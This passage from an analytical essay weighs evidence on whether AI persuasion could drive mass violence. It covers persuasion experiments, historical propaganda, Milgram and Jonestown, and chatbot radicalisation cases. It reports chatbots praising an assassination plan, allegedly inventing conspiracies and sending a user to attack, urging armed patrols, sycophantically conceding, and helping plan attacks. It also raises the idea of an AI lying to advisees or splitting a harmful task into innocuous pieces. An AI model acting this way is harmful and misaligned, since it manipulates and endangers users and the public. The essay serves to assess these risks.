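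The results also varied by topic and country. Compared with the cards, the AI did best on investment and worst on health, and people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that success in one area is a poor guide to success in another. If an AI's skill at recommending investment funds doesn't predict its skill at recommending food supplements, it is unlikely to predict its skill at inciting violence.

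### From a pound to mass harm

The participants in all of these studies were paid volunteers. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing tax policy with an unfamiliar chatbot. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could persuade a whole population through such conversations. It is a weaker objection to the other two cases, because the lonely man and the minister already choose to talk to an AI every day.

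The acts were also necessarily low-stakes. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing people real harm for an experiment would be indefensible. They invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told the participants so afterwards.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it matters a great deal that people in these experiments had little to lose by being persuaded. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that persuading people to act against their own interests is a different task from persuading them when they have little to lose. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. They think the outcome depends so heavily on chance that even a perfect persuader would often fail, and that humans already perform close to the limit.

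*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, lists this prediction among those that have already failed or soon will. It questions whether anyone can tell a natural limit from a limit of human ability. For example, human efforts to predict protein shapes had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

The contest with the debaters supports the reply's point about limits, since it shows that trained humans were not close to the limit of persuasion on political opinions, at least in text. But Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests, and nobody has tested it properly so far.

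The donation experiment shows that an AI can influence what people do, including getting them to give away money they could have kept, and that it can do this better than professionals. But most people would be quite happy to have given 21p to help children, so it doesn't follow that the AI could get them to give away their savings, let alone hurt someone. It would be most useful to know how quickly the AI's influence falls the more people have to give up. The petition study varied the bonus between 50p and £4, which covers very little of that range.

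People can also act against their own interests because of a false belief, as the minister does, and that seems much easier to bring about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which an AI tried to make 108 people make mistakes. The participants had a $30 incentive and worked for half an hour on realistic problems with 40,000 words of documents. The AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. In another experiment, also with money at stake, people changed their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 points after talking to an AI and by 9 after talking to another person.

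Neither result settles the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor, because the first experiment had no human persuaders to compare with and the people in the second were not trained. But both experiments are closer to the minister's situation than any petition is, since the people in them, like her, had a lot to read and good reason to get it right.

Average effects can also be misleading when the harm would come from a few unusual people. Costello and colleagues estimated that the quarter of their participants who were easiest to move shifted more than twice as far as the quarter who were hardest, and an average could hide an even more extreme response from one person. Suppose that 10,000 people talked to an AI and none of them did anything violent. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate of violence could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would be 300,000 people among a billion users.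 It could also be zero, and a study of this size could not distinguish between the two.

### Long relationships and life outside the laboratory

The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the policy experiments, five to ten months after they had taken part. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave people from it a new £1 bonus and found no sign that either the AI or the canvassers still influenced what they gave.

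The fact that some of the effect lasted is useful evidence that people had changed their minds and were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the loss of about six-sevenths of it is a real problem for any scenario in which an AI plants an idea and waits. The loss doesn't matter if people act immediately. The donors had already given their money to the charity, and the minister has to believe in the attack only until the missiles are launched.

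An AI can also talk to the same person repeatedly. The lonely man talks to his chatbot every night, but no experiment described here lasted more than a few sessions. Ten conversations would move him 19 points if each moved him another 1.9, but only about 2 points if the later ones added nothing to the first. Nobody knows which is closer, and it may depend on whether the chatbot keeps saying new things.

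Bengio and colleagues report that people who interact with an AI for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find it persuasive. They also cite several studies in which products designed to keep people engaged fostered psychological dependence. Tens of millions of people now use companion apps, which are built for long, personal contact.

Other evidence is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, but people who used AI often were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. But a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that frequent users were just as likely as anyone else to fall for a deception. Familiarity with AI may make people harder to persuade, while trust makes them easier to persuade. If so, an AI adviser would be especially dangerous if people used it constantly and never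 caught it being wrong.

The short experiments also paired strangers. An AI that someone has consulted for two years has a relationship with that person that the debaters lacked. The minister's human aides have such a relationship with the minister too, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to rivals whom the listener already knows and trusts.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing work published before December 2025, found many examples of people using AI to influence others, but little systematic evidence that this was widespread or worked better than human efforts. When AI companies investigated covert campaigns that used their models, they found few signs that people had shared the content widely. AI produced only about 1 per cent of the posts that social media users saw flagged as misleading. Hackenburg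 and colleagues write that political campaigns and covert operations have since reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects in ordinary life. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, though this obstacle disappears when the target starts the conversation. People have more to lose by changing their minds about something that affects them. They also usually hear from the other side, which protects the minister far more than the lonely man, who has nobody else to talk to.

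In the most disturbing reports from outside the laboratory, some users developed delusions or killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Investigations are continuing, and it is hard to know what would have happened to these people without a chatbot. But these cases involve months of private, emotional contact. Experiments that last 15 minutes can't reproduce that, so their results aren't a reason to dismiss these cases.

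Researchers could study long relationships between people and AI advisers without hurting anyone. They might give volunteers an AI adviser for several months in a game played for small sums of money. The adviser would give good advice every day until one day near the end, when it would lie. The number of volunteers who checked that advice before acting on it would be better evidence about the minister than many more petitions would be.

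## What human persuaders have achieved: propaganda, obedience and cults

Human persuaders have tried to bring about mass killing, and killing has sometimes followed. Their record is the baseline for judging how dangerous a persuasive AI could be. If the best propagandists persuaded large numbers of ordinary people to kill, an AI that only equalled them would already be dangerous. But a more persuasive speaker might add little if the killing depended mostly on armies, fear and orders from officials.

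It is hard to tell which is true, because the people who broadcast hatred usually also hand out the weapons. To isolate the effect of the broadcasts, researchers need to compare places where people could hear them with otherwise similar places where they couldn't.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a popular radio station that members of the same movement had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence. An international tribunal later convicted the station's founders.

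Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much difference the station made. A hill between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, so one village might receive RTLM clearly while another nearby received nothing. He predicted reception across the country in squares 90 metres wide, then compared villages in the same commune, the next administrative unit up, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on where hills blocked the signal, and that should have been unrelated to how much people hated their neighbours.

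He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. There were about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 of violence by individuals. Full reception raised prosecutions in a village by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no reception. But most villages had poor reception or none, so the national effect was much smaller. He attributes 9.9 per cent of all participation, or about 51,000 people, to RTLM.

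The station's share of militia violence was larger, at 29 per cent. Most of this violence occurred in villages near those that could hear the broadcasts, probably because listeners in the militias recruited or joined attacks there. Radio Rwanda, the state station, was much less extreme and had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the violence.

If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, a tenth of the genocide's total, though Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative. Not all of this effect was persuasion. The station's message was "kill or be killed", and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so for a Hutu listener the message was partly a threat. Listeners also learned that they could take their victims' property without punishment, and some killers later talked about the cows and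 sheet metal they had brought home. The estimate therefore includes the effects of coercion and material gain as well as persuasion, and a chatbot with no militia behind it could not make the same threat believable.

Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, argues that radio played a smaller role. In 2002 he surveyed 210 perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that a local official or a group of violent men had come to their house, or found them at a market or a bar, and told them to join in. The timing also supports a smaller role. Most of the killing was over by early May, while most of the surviving inflammatory broadcasts date from mid-May or later, although many recordings are missing.

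Straus did find that RTLM directed some attacks in and around the capital by naming people and places, and that it showed everyone which side had power. Perpetrators who said that radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing, though they may have chosen the station because they already agreed with it. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) repeats his conclusion that the effects were real but marginal.

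The two accounts are closer than they look. In Straus's survey, 15 per cent said that radio had led them to take part, which is more than Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of 10 per cent. The survey could also miss radio's indirect influence, because a man whose neighbour heard the broadcast and then came to fetch him would truthfully say that the neighbour had recruited him. One militia member used to listen to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climb down and tell people what he had heard.

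Danning (2018) tells that story in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* to question the whole method. A village's reception does not show how many of its people listened. People carried radios to work in the fields, often on higher ground where the signal was better, and they listened together in bars. The 1991 census found radios in 34 per cent of households, yet on Yanagizawa-Drott's figures only about 20 per cent of people could receive the station. Danning, who works for an American free-speech organisation, also found that a village's reception did not help predict its number of prosecutions when he tested the model on villages it had not been fitted to.

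The prediction test is a good reason to treat the 10 per cent figure as uncertain. The point about listening is weaker, because random errors in measuring who heard the station would normally make its effect look smaller than it was. Sources also disagree about which of the station's two transmitters was stronger. Yanagizawa-Drott's data, from a Rwandan government agency, put the stronger one on a mountain in the north-west, but a technician whose tribunal testimony Straus cited said it was the one in the capital. An error in the transmitter data would change the map on which the estimate depends.

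Danning also describes what happened in Maraba, a commune with poor radio reception. No killing took place there for nearly two weeks after the genocide began elsewhere. Then the country's new president visited. The killing started the next day, and within four days most of the local Tutsis were dead. In a sense the president was also persuading people, but his words mattered because of his office and the men who would enforce them.

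### Hitler's speeches and German radio

Adolf Hitler is the example most people give of a man who talked a nation into catastrophe. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933, he gave 455 public speeches to a total audience of at least 4.5 million. Over the same period, his party grew from under 3 per cent of the vote to become the largest in parliament.

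Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches caused the rise. Hitler chose his venues, so simply comparing the places he visited with the rest would be misleading. They estimated how likely each area was to get a visit, using factors such as its number of voters, the strength of the local party and the distance to an airfield. They then paired each area he visited with a similar one he didn't, and compared how the vote changed.

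Hitler's speeches made hardly any difference. Most of the estimated effects were within one per cent of eligible voters in either direction, and few were distinguishable from zero. The exception was the second round of the 1932 presidential election, which Hitler lost. The campaign lasted six days, and Hitler flew to 21 rallies while the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, did not campaign in person. According to IFLScience, Hitler gained one or two percentage points where he held rallies.

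This method can't detect an influence that was equally strong everywhere, such as Hitler's growing fame. The speeches may also have brought in money and party members. Even so, if his speeches had the power that people often attribute to them, the towns where he spoke should have moved towards him more than the towns where he didn't. Selb and Munzert think unemployment, weak institutions and a loss of faith in the established parties did much more to bring him to power.

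Radio had a clearer effect, and whether it hurt or helped the Nazis depended on who controlled it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with stronger and weaker signals. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side and gave the Nazis no airtime. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. In the election five weeks later, his party won 43.9 per cent of the vote, including about 2.9 points due to radio.

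A gain of 2.9 points in five weeks is substantial, but the party already had a third of the vote and now controlled the police. It was also arresting Communist leaders and attacking its opponents' meetings. Radio seems to have done more to recruit people who were close to joining. Adena and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 58 per cent of the party's new members in the first months of Nazi control.

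They also studied what propaganda did once the dictatorship was secure. On average, a stronger radio signal went with more deportations of Jews before 1942, which they attribute mostly to denunciations by ordinary Germans, and with more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. But the effect depended on whether a town had a long history of antisemitism, which they judged by whether Jews had been massacred there during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier. In towns where they had been, radio had between 2.6 and 3.8 times its average effect. In towns that had a Jewish community at the time but no massacre, a moderately stronger signal went with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters.

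This pattern fits well with Mercier's theory that people reject messages that clash with what they already believe. A chatbot might avoid the backlash by finding out what someone thinks of a minority before saying anything about that minority, but this would not make people who disagreed easier to convert.

### Milgram's experiments

The Rwandan and German cases involved old hatreds. The psychologist Stanley Milgram wanted to know how far people would go in hurting someone they had no reason to hate. At Yale University in 1961 and 1962, he told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. As the voltage rose, he complained, demanded to be let out, screamed and eventually stopped responding.

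When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter had four set phrases to use in order, starting with a request to continue and ending with a statement that the volunteer had no other choice. The experimenter made no threats, and the volunteers knew they could keep their payment whatever happened. Psychiatrists whom Milgram asked beforehand expected about one person in a thousand to give the strongest shock, but 65 per cent did in the best-known version of the experiment.

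Milgram ran many variations, which he described in his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*. Small changes in the situation made an enormous difference.

| Situation | Volunteers who went to 450 volts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Another person gives the shocks while the volunteer does a side task | Over 90 |
| Victim in the next room, experimenter beside the volunteer | 65 |
| The same, in a plain office with no visible link to Yale | About 48 |
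| Victim in the same room | 40 |
| Volunteer has to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate | 30 |
| Experimenter gives the instructions by telephone | Just over 20 |
| An apparent fellow volunteer, not the experimenter, proposes the higher shocks | 20 |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse to continue | 10 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 |

Today's AI systems are in roughly the position of the experimenter on the telephone, and some of the volunteers in that version gave weaker shocks than they reported. The telephone removed a man in a laboratory coat whom the volunteer would have had to defy to his face. It did not make his argument less persuasive, since there was hardly any argument. However, these volunteers had met the experimenter only minutes earlier, and nobody has run the telephone version with a voice that the volunteer had trusted for two years.

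The top row is more worrying, because nearly everybody kept going when their own part was a small technical task and somebody else pressed the switch. Large organisations divide work in much the same way, and an AI trying to do something terrible could ask each person for a harmless-looking piece of it.

Milgram thought his volunteers had stopped seeing themselves as responsible and had become instruments of the experimenter's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific work they were helping with. Part of their evidence is the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and every volunteer who heard that phrase refused to go on. If people were only obeying,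 an order should have worked better than an appeal to science. But the fourth phrase always came last, so only the most reluctant volunteers heard it.

A third explanation is that many of them didn't believe they were doing serious harm. In recorded interviews straight after the experiment, obedient volunteers often said they had trusted the experimenter not to let anyone get hurt. The historian Gina Perry and others reanalysed Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who were more certain the shocks were real were less likely to go to the end. If this explanation is right, Milgram's 65 per cent obedience rate overstates how many people will knowingly do serious harm to a stranger when told to.

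That is reassuring about the lonely man, who can't tell himself that his knife won't hurt anyone, but much less so about the defence minister, who trusts an apparent expert about what her action will do. Such trust may explain much of the obedience Milgram saw.

### Jonestown

Jonestown looks like the purest case of people being persuaded to die. On 18 November 1978, more than 900 members of an American church, the Peoples Temple, died at their jungle settlement in Guyana after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to drink poison. In a surviving recording, Jones says that soldiers are coming and will torture the children, and that dying together is a revolutionary act. One member, Christine Miller, asks whether they could go to the Soviet Union instead and says that the babies deserve to live. Other members shout her down.

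Jones relied on more than a speech to achieve this. Many of his followers had belonged to the church for years and had given it their homes and savings. At Jonestown they depended on him for food and shelter. His staff held their passports and censored their letters, and loudspeakers played his voice across the settlement. He had made them rehearse mass suicide. That afternoon some of his men had murdered a visiting US congressman and four other people at a nearby airstrip, so the members had reason to believe soldiers would come. Armed guards stood around the meeting.

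About a third of the dead at Jonestown were children, who did not choose to die. Adults poisoned the children first, and many parents may have had no wish to live after that. Some adults clearly drank the poison willingly, but nobody knows how many would have left if there had been no guards and they had had somewhere to go.

A rough comparison is possible because the order also went by radio from Jonestown to church members in Guyana's capital, about 150 miles away. One woman there died with her three children. Dozens of others, including Jones's son Stephan, refused. Unlike the people at Jonestown, they had no guards around them or crowd urging them on, and they could walk out into a city. But they also had not heard the speech, and some had already lost faith in Jones, so the guards and the crowd can't explain the whole difference.

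Jones persuaded people to die, and only a small group of his men attacked outsiders. He did not try to turn hundreds of devoted followers into mass murderers, which would have been a different task. Few cults have tried to kill strangers on a large scale, and the best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo in Japan.

### What an AI could supply by talking

The large-scale killing in these cases drew on existing hostility or fear, control of institutions, and pressure from people nearby, and it took time. Milgram's experiment lasted under an hour and needed no hostility, but it relied on an institution's standing and an authority figure in the room.

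Time would be the easiest thing for an AI to supply. Jones spent more than twenty years building a following of a few thousand, and Hitler could spend only an evening in each town. A chatbot can talk with millions of people every evening for years, though nobody knows whether the extra hours would keep increasing its influence.

An AI probably can't create much hostility where there is none, judging by the German towns where the propaganda backfired. But it can look for people who are already hostile and make their grievance worse by agreeing with it. In Rwanda, the broadcasters exploited a civil war and the assassination of a president. An AI would have to wait for events like these or invent them.

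Social pressure is harder for an AI to reproduce. A chatbot can approve and disapprove, which may matter a great deal to someone with no other company. It could also run dozens of invented members of an online group who all seemed to agree, which might reproduce some of what the crowd did to Christine Miller. But there would be no armed neighbours at the door, and anyone could escape the pressure by closing a laptop, although people who had organised their whole lives around the group might not want to.

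Conversation alone can't supply soldiers, guards or a promise that the police won't intervene. An AI could get these only through somebody who already has them, for example by helping a dictator and influencing what he does. Persuading that one person would then matter more than persuading a crowd.

### Two ways to read the record

A sceptic can argue that persuasion had less effect in each of these cases than people tend to think. Hitler's speeches barely moved the vote in the places where he gave them. RTLM had a government, an army and militias on its side, yet by the best available estimate it accounted for only a tenth of those who took part in the genocide. If an AI had doubled the station's effect, the same simple arithmetic suggests that another 51,000 people would have taken part, compared with more than 450,000 who would have done so without the station. That increase would have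 been horrifying, but persuasion would still not have been the main cause.

The other reading is that human persuaders have already been good enough to cause catastrophes. Armies and militias are made up of people somebody recruited, who obey partly because each expects the others to. Hitler left prison in 1924 with a banned party and no office. Eight years later he was chancellor, and the regime he built murdered millions. He needed an economic disaster and a lot of luck, but no superhuman ability. On this view, the sceptic is wrong to list institutions as an alternative to persuasion, because persuasion is one way people gain control of them.

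The second reading seems right about how such movements begin, and it makes the first of the five steps less important. An AI would not have to persuade better than the best human to help a violent movement grow, especially in a country already in crisis. But that doesn't mean that talk is usually enough. Many people have wanted to do what Hitler did and have talked just as constantly, and almost all of them failed. The second reading also describes people organising in public for years, and nothing in Rwanda, Germany or Guyana shows anyone turning a contented person into a killer through a private conversation.

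Propagandists in Rwanda and Germany told their listeners that killing would make their own people safer or richer. Nobody could honestly promise that about a plan to kill everyone. Jones came closest to getting people to join a plan that would kill them too, but he did it with about a thousand people, after years of preparation and with armed men around them. An AI that wanted human extinction would have to be far more persuasive than Jones, or hide from its helpers what they were helping with.

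## Could chatbots radicalise someone who then kills on a mass scale?

Unlike the propagandists in Rwanda and Germany, who addressed crowds, the lonely man's chatbot talks only to him. It would have to change his behaviour as well as his beliefs, and radicalisation researchers treat these as separate problems.

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to be violent. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, through legal activism and lawbreaking, to attacks on civilians. Someone can climb one pyramid without climbing the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99 per cent of people with radical opinions never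 act on them. Some people join a violent group without sharing its opinions, because a brother or girlfriend belongs to it or because they want excitement.

A chatbot could therefore make thousands of people's opinions more extreme without causing a single attack. The experiments in which AI systems raised belief in conspiracy theories measured little besides opinions. But a chatbot might also lead someone to act without changing their opinions much, for instance by making a vague plan feel possible. Experts who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones (2026) that attacks usually have several causes, but that chatbots can speed up both violent thinking and planning. Getting technical help can make a would-be attacker feel powerful, so help with planning may also strengthen the motive.

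### What a chatbot could add

Human recruiters have to spend a lot of time on each recruit. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026) describes Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of the Islamic State group who moved to Syria and recruited people through Facebook and Telegram. He won their trust by being informal and personal, and he reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in an attack on a Malaysian bar in June 2016. Few recruiters are that good, and even Wanndy could hold far fewer conversations than a chatbot, which can hold millions. A chatbot can also have some of a recruiter's effect without having an ideology, if it agrees with what the user already thinks.

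*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, examines this risk in private conversations about Jews, women and migrants. The institute tested general chatbots and AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* highlights two of the conversations. Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab, told a user who was afraid of crime by migrants to buy guns and form a patrol of "trusted White men". Nomi, a companion, gradually gave way in a conversation about feminism, and after ten exchanges it said it would no longer defend feminism. Giving in as Nomi did, rather than adding to a user's fears as Arya did, is probably the more common failure in products that companies build to please people.

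*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations, has separate categories for a chatbot that accepts a user's violent anger and one that helps with violence. Accepting the anger can be harmless, and good therapists do it all the time, but an angry person may mistake this for support for violence. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, argues that someone sufficiently unstable may take a chatbot's agreement as confirmation of any fantasy, romantic or violent.

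A chatbot's agreement carries more weight when the chatbot is also a companion. According to *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, companion products simulate a lasting identity and an emotional bond, which ordinary chatbots were not built to do. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, has warned that the popularity of sex chatbots shows how "terrorist chatbots" could become a new route to radicalisation, as GNET reports. Someone with no other company could care more about keeping the companion's approval than about being right.

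Conversations with a chatbot are also private and available at any hour. A man who tells a friend he wants revenge may alarm the friend, and he may calm down before they can talk again. A chatbot answers at once, and nobody else hears. But the company that runs it can read what he types. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who carried out a deadly school shooting in Canada but had not told the authorities, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). A contractor that already directs users at risk of self-harm to support services is now considering doing the same for users at risk of violent extremism.

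A chatbot's constant availability could also prevent violence. The lonely man's chatbot began by asking how he would feel after taking revenge, and if it had kept asking such questions, he might have stayed at home. ISD's research suggests that chatbots could help to disrupt extremist beliefs as well as deepen them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because police have no record of people who calm down and don't attack.

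### Chail and his companion

The clearest court findings come from Britain. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he had created on the app Replika and regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise".

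Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and had acted on them, before he became psychotic. He had also applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. So the companion did not create the intention. Yeo concludes that it reinforced a desire for revenge that Chail already had, which seems right. We cannot tell from the messages alone whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

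Yeo draws the same conclusion about two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. Both had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots, but the chatbots were not the main source of their beliefs. Pledging allegiance is also much less serious than carrying out an attack, and a detention is not a criminal conviction.

### The claim that Gemini created the intention

The most serious allegation concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who worked in his father's business in Florida. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026) recounts the allegations in his family's lawsuit against Google. In August 2025 he was using its chatbot Gemini to plan travel and help with writing. After he switched to voice mode, Gemini told him that it was conscious and in love with him, and that federal agents were watching him to hide the truth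 about AI. On 29 September it sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck and any witnesses, saying the truck was carrying a humanoid robot. He went, but no truck appeared. He killed himself soon afterwards.

Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect, although it works hard to keep users in touch with reality. A lawsuit can't establish that chatbots can start radicalisation, though The New Republic presents this case as proof that they can. The family's claim is plausible, because nothing in their account suggests that Gavalas had a grievance or an interest in violence before August. But relatives don't always know what someone is thinking, and a court would have to consider his mental health and how he used the role-play.

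If the family is right, the chatbot gave Gavalas a false picture of the world in which an attack made sense, without teaching him to hate anyone. That makes him more like the defence minister than the lonely man. It would also mean a chatbot can bring someone close to violence without the years of grievance that researchers usually look for. But Gavalas could check part of that picture, and when he arrived, the truck he expected wasn't there.

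### Attackers who wanted help

In most of the other known cases from 2025 and 2026, the attacker seems to have already intended the attack and used the chatbot as an assistant. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes two cases from 2025. Logs showed that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about avoiding the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three female classmates in May. Working on the manifesto for months could also have hardened his views, so this case may partly resemble Chail's.

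The clearest example of planning help from a chatbot involves an organised group. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The cell's members already had an ideology and a group to belong to.

In February 2026, there was a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that the attacker allegedly planned it with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended doing so. There is a similar allegation about a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. Even if the allegations about planning are true,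 they don't show whether a chatbot made the attackers want to kill.

### How common this is

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, reviewed the evidence in October 2026 in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The review counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one, a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in August allegedly used AI to plan a school attack. The review also cites a Cambridge University project's interviews with militants of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they use chatbots a lot.

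Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that tracks how terrorists use the internet, has a longer list that covers mass violence as well as terrorism. It includes more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with operations, linked to more than 70 deaths. Both counts concern help with preparing attacks, so they are little evidence of what motivated the attackers. The link to deaths also doesn't show that the attackers would have killed fewer people without AI.

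These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers would have used a chatbot anyway. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* says the company, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. With that many users, some attackers will be among them even if chatbots influence nobody. A better test would compare attackers with similar people who did not attack, to see whether the attackers had talked to chatbots more, or differently.

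Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services see the terrorist threat as persistent, with national threat levels broadly the same as a year earlier. Most of these reports came out in 2025, so they could have missed a recent change. GNET calls radicalisation by chatbot exceedingly rare, but argues that a chatbot is still far more likely than a film to drive someone to violence. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier, but not to change terrorism suddenly.

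Yeo knows of no organised use of chatbots to radicalise people, but expects AI agents to be worse. An extremist could set agents to look for vulnerable people online, contact them through invented personas and draw them into private groups. That would remove one of the few limits on a chatbot, which has to wait for people to come to it.

### Testing chatbots with invented users

Researchers can't ethically try to radicalise real people, so they test what chatbots say to invented ones. The Christchurch Call Foundation and its partner, Digital Public Square, produced one such test, the Elevate benchmark, which covers 11 chatbots. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019.

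Windeler and Rice, who work on the project, say the team writes opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send. The messages are based on research into real extremists, and a panel of experts checks them. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot, because safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Human experts score the results, and the team compares their scores with those of AI judges.

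In some of the scenarios, a user is looking for information, and the chatbot should recognise the danger and hold back part or all of the answer. In others, the user has a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making their views more extreme. Rice told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that a chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. The team didn't require all the judges to agree, because even experts disagree about when venting becomes dangerous. A chatbot that ended every angry conversation would pass many safety tests, but it would also cut off people it might have calmed down.

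Elevate can therefore help developers see which chatbots behave badly, but it can't show how many people would become violent after talking to a chatbot that failed.

A less subtle test found that chatbots gave help with planning violence much more readily than they encouraged it. Testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses from ten popular chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of the ten helped to plan violent attacks. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases. The testers asked for this help, so the results don't suggest that ordinary teenagers often get it by accident.

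Some researchers replace the human target with an AI as well. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 3,309 personas based on real answers to an American social survey. A second copy of the model then tried to make each persona's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how much money it would give for it, and whether it would go to war. All three measures rose compared with a neutral conversation, and the effect was larger when the second model worked on a belief the persona already cared about.

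That last result agrees with much of the evidence from humans, but the rest of the experiment suggests that simulations may be a poor guide to human violence. The personas also became more willing to go to war over beliefs they had called unimportant, including the view that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, which nobody would die for. A language model playing a character tends to go along with the conversation, and it has no job, family or freedom to lose by agreeing to fight. Seckin and colleagues draw their conclusions about AI agents, for which the experiment is good evidence, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the rate of violence among people.

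### People who want to destroy humanity

The attacks described so far are much too small to count as a catastrophe. For the lonely man's route to lead to one, a chatbot would have to produce someone with both the desire and the ability to kill on an enormous scale.

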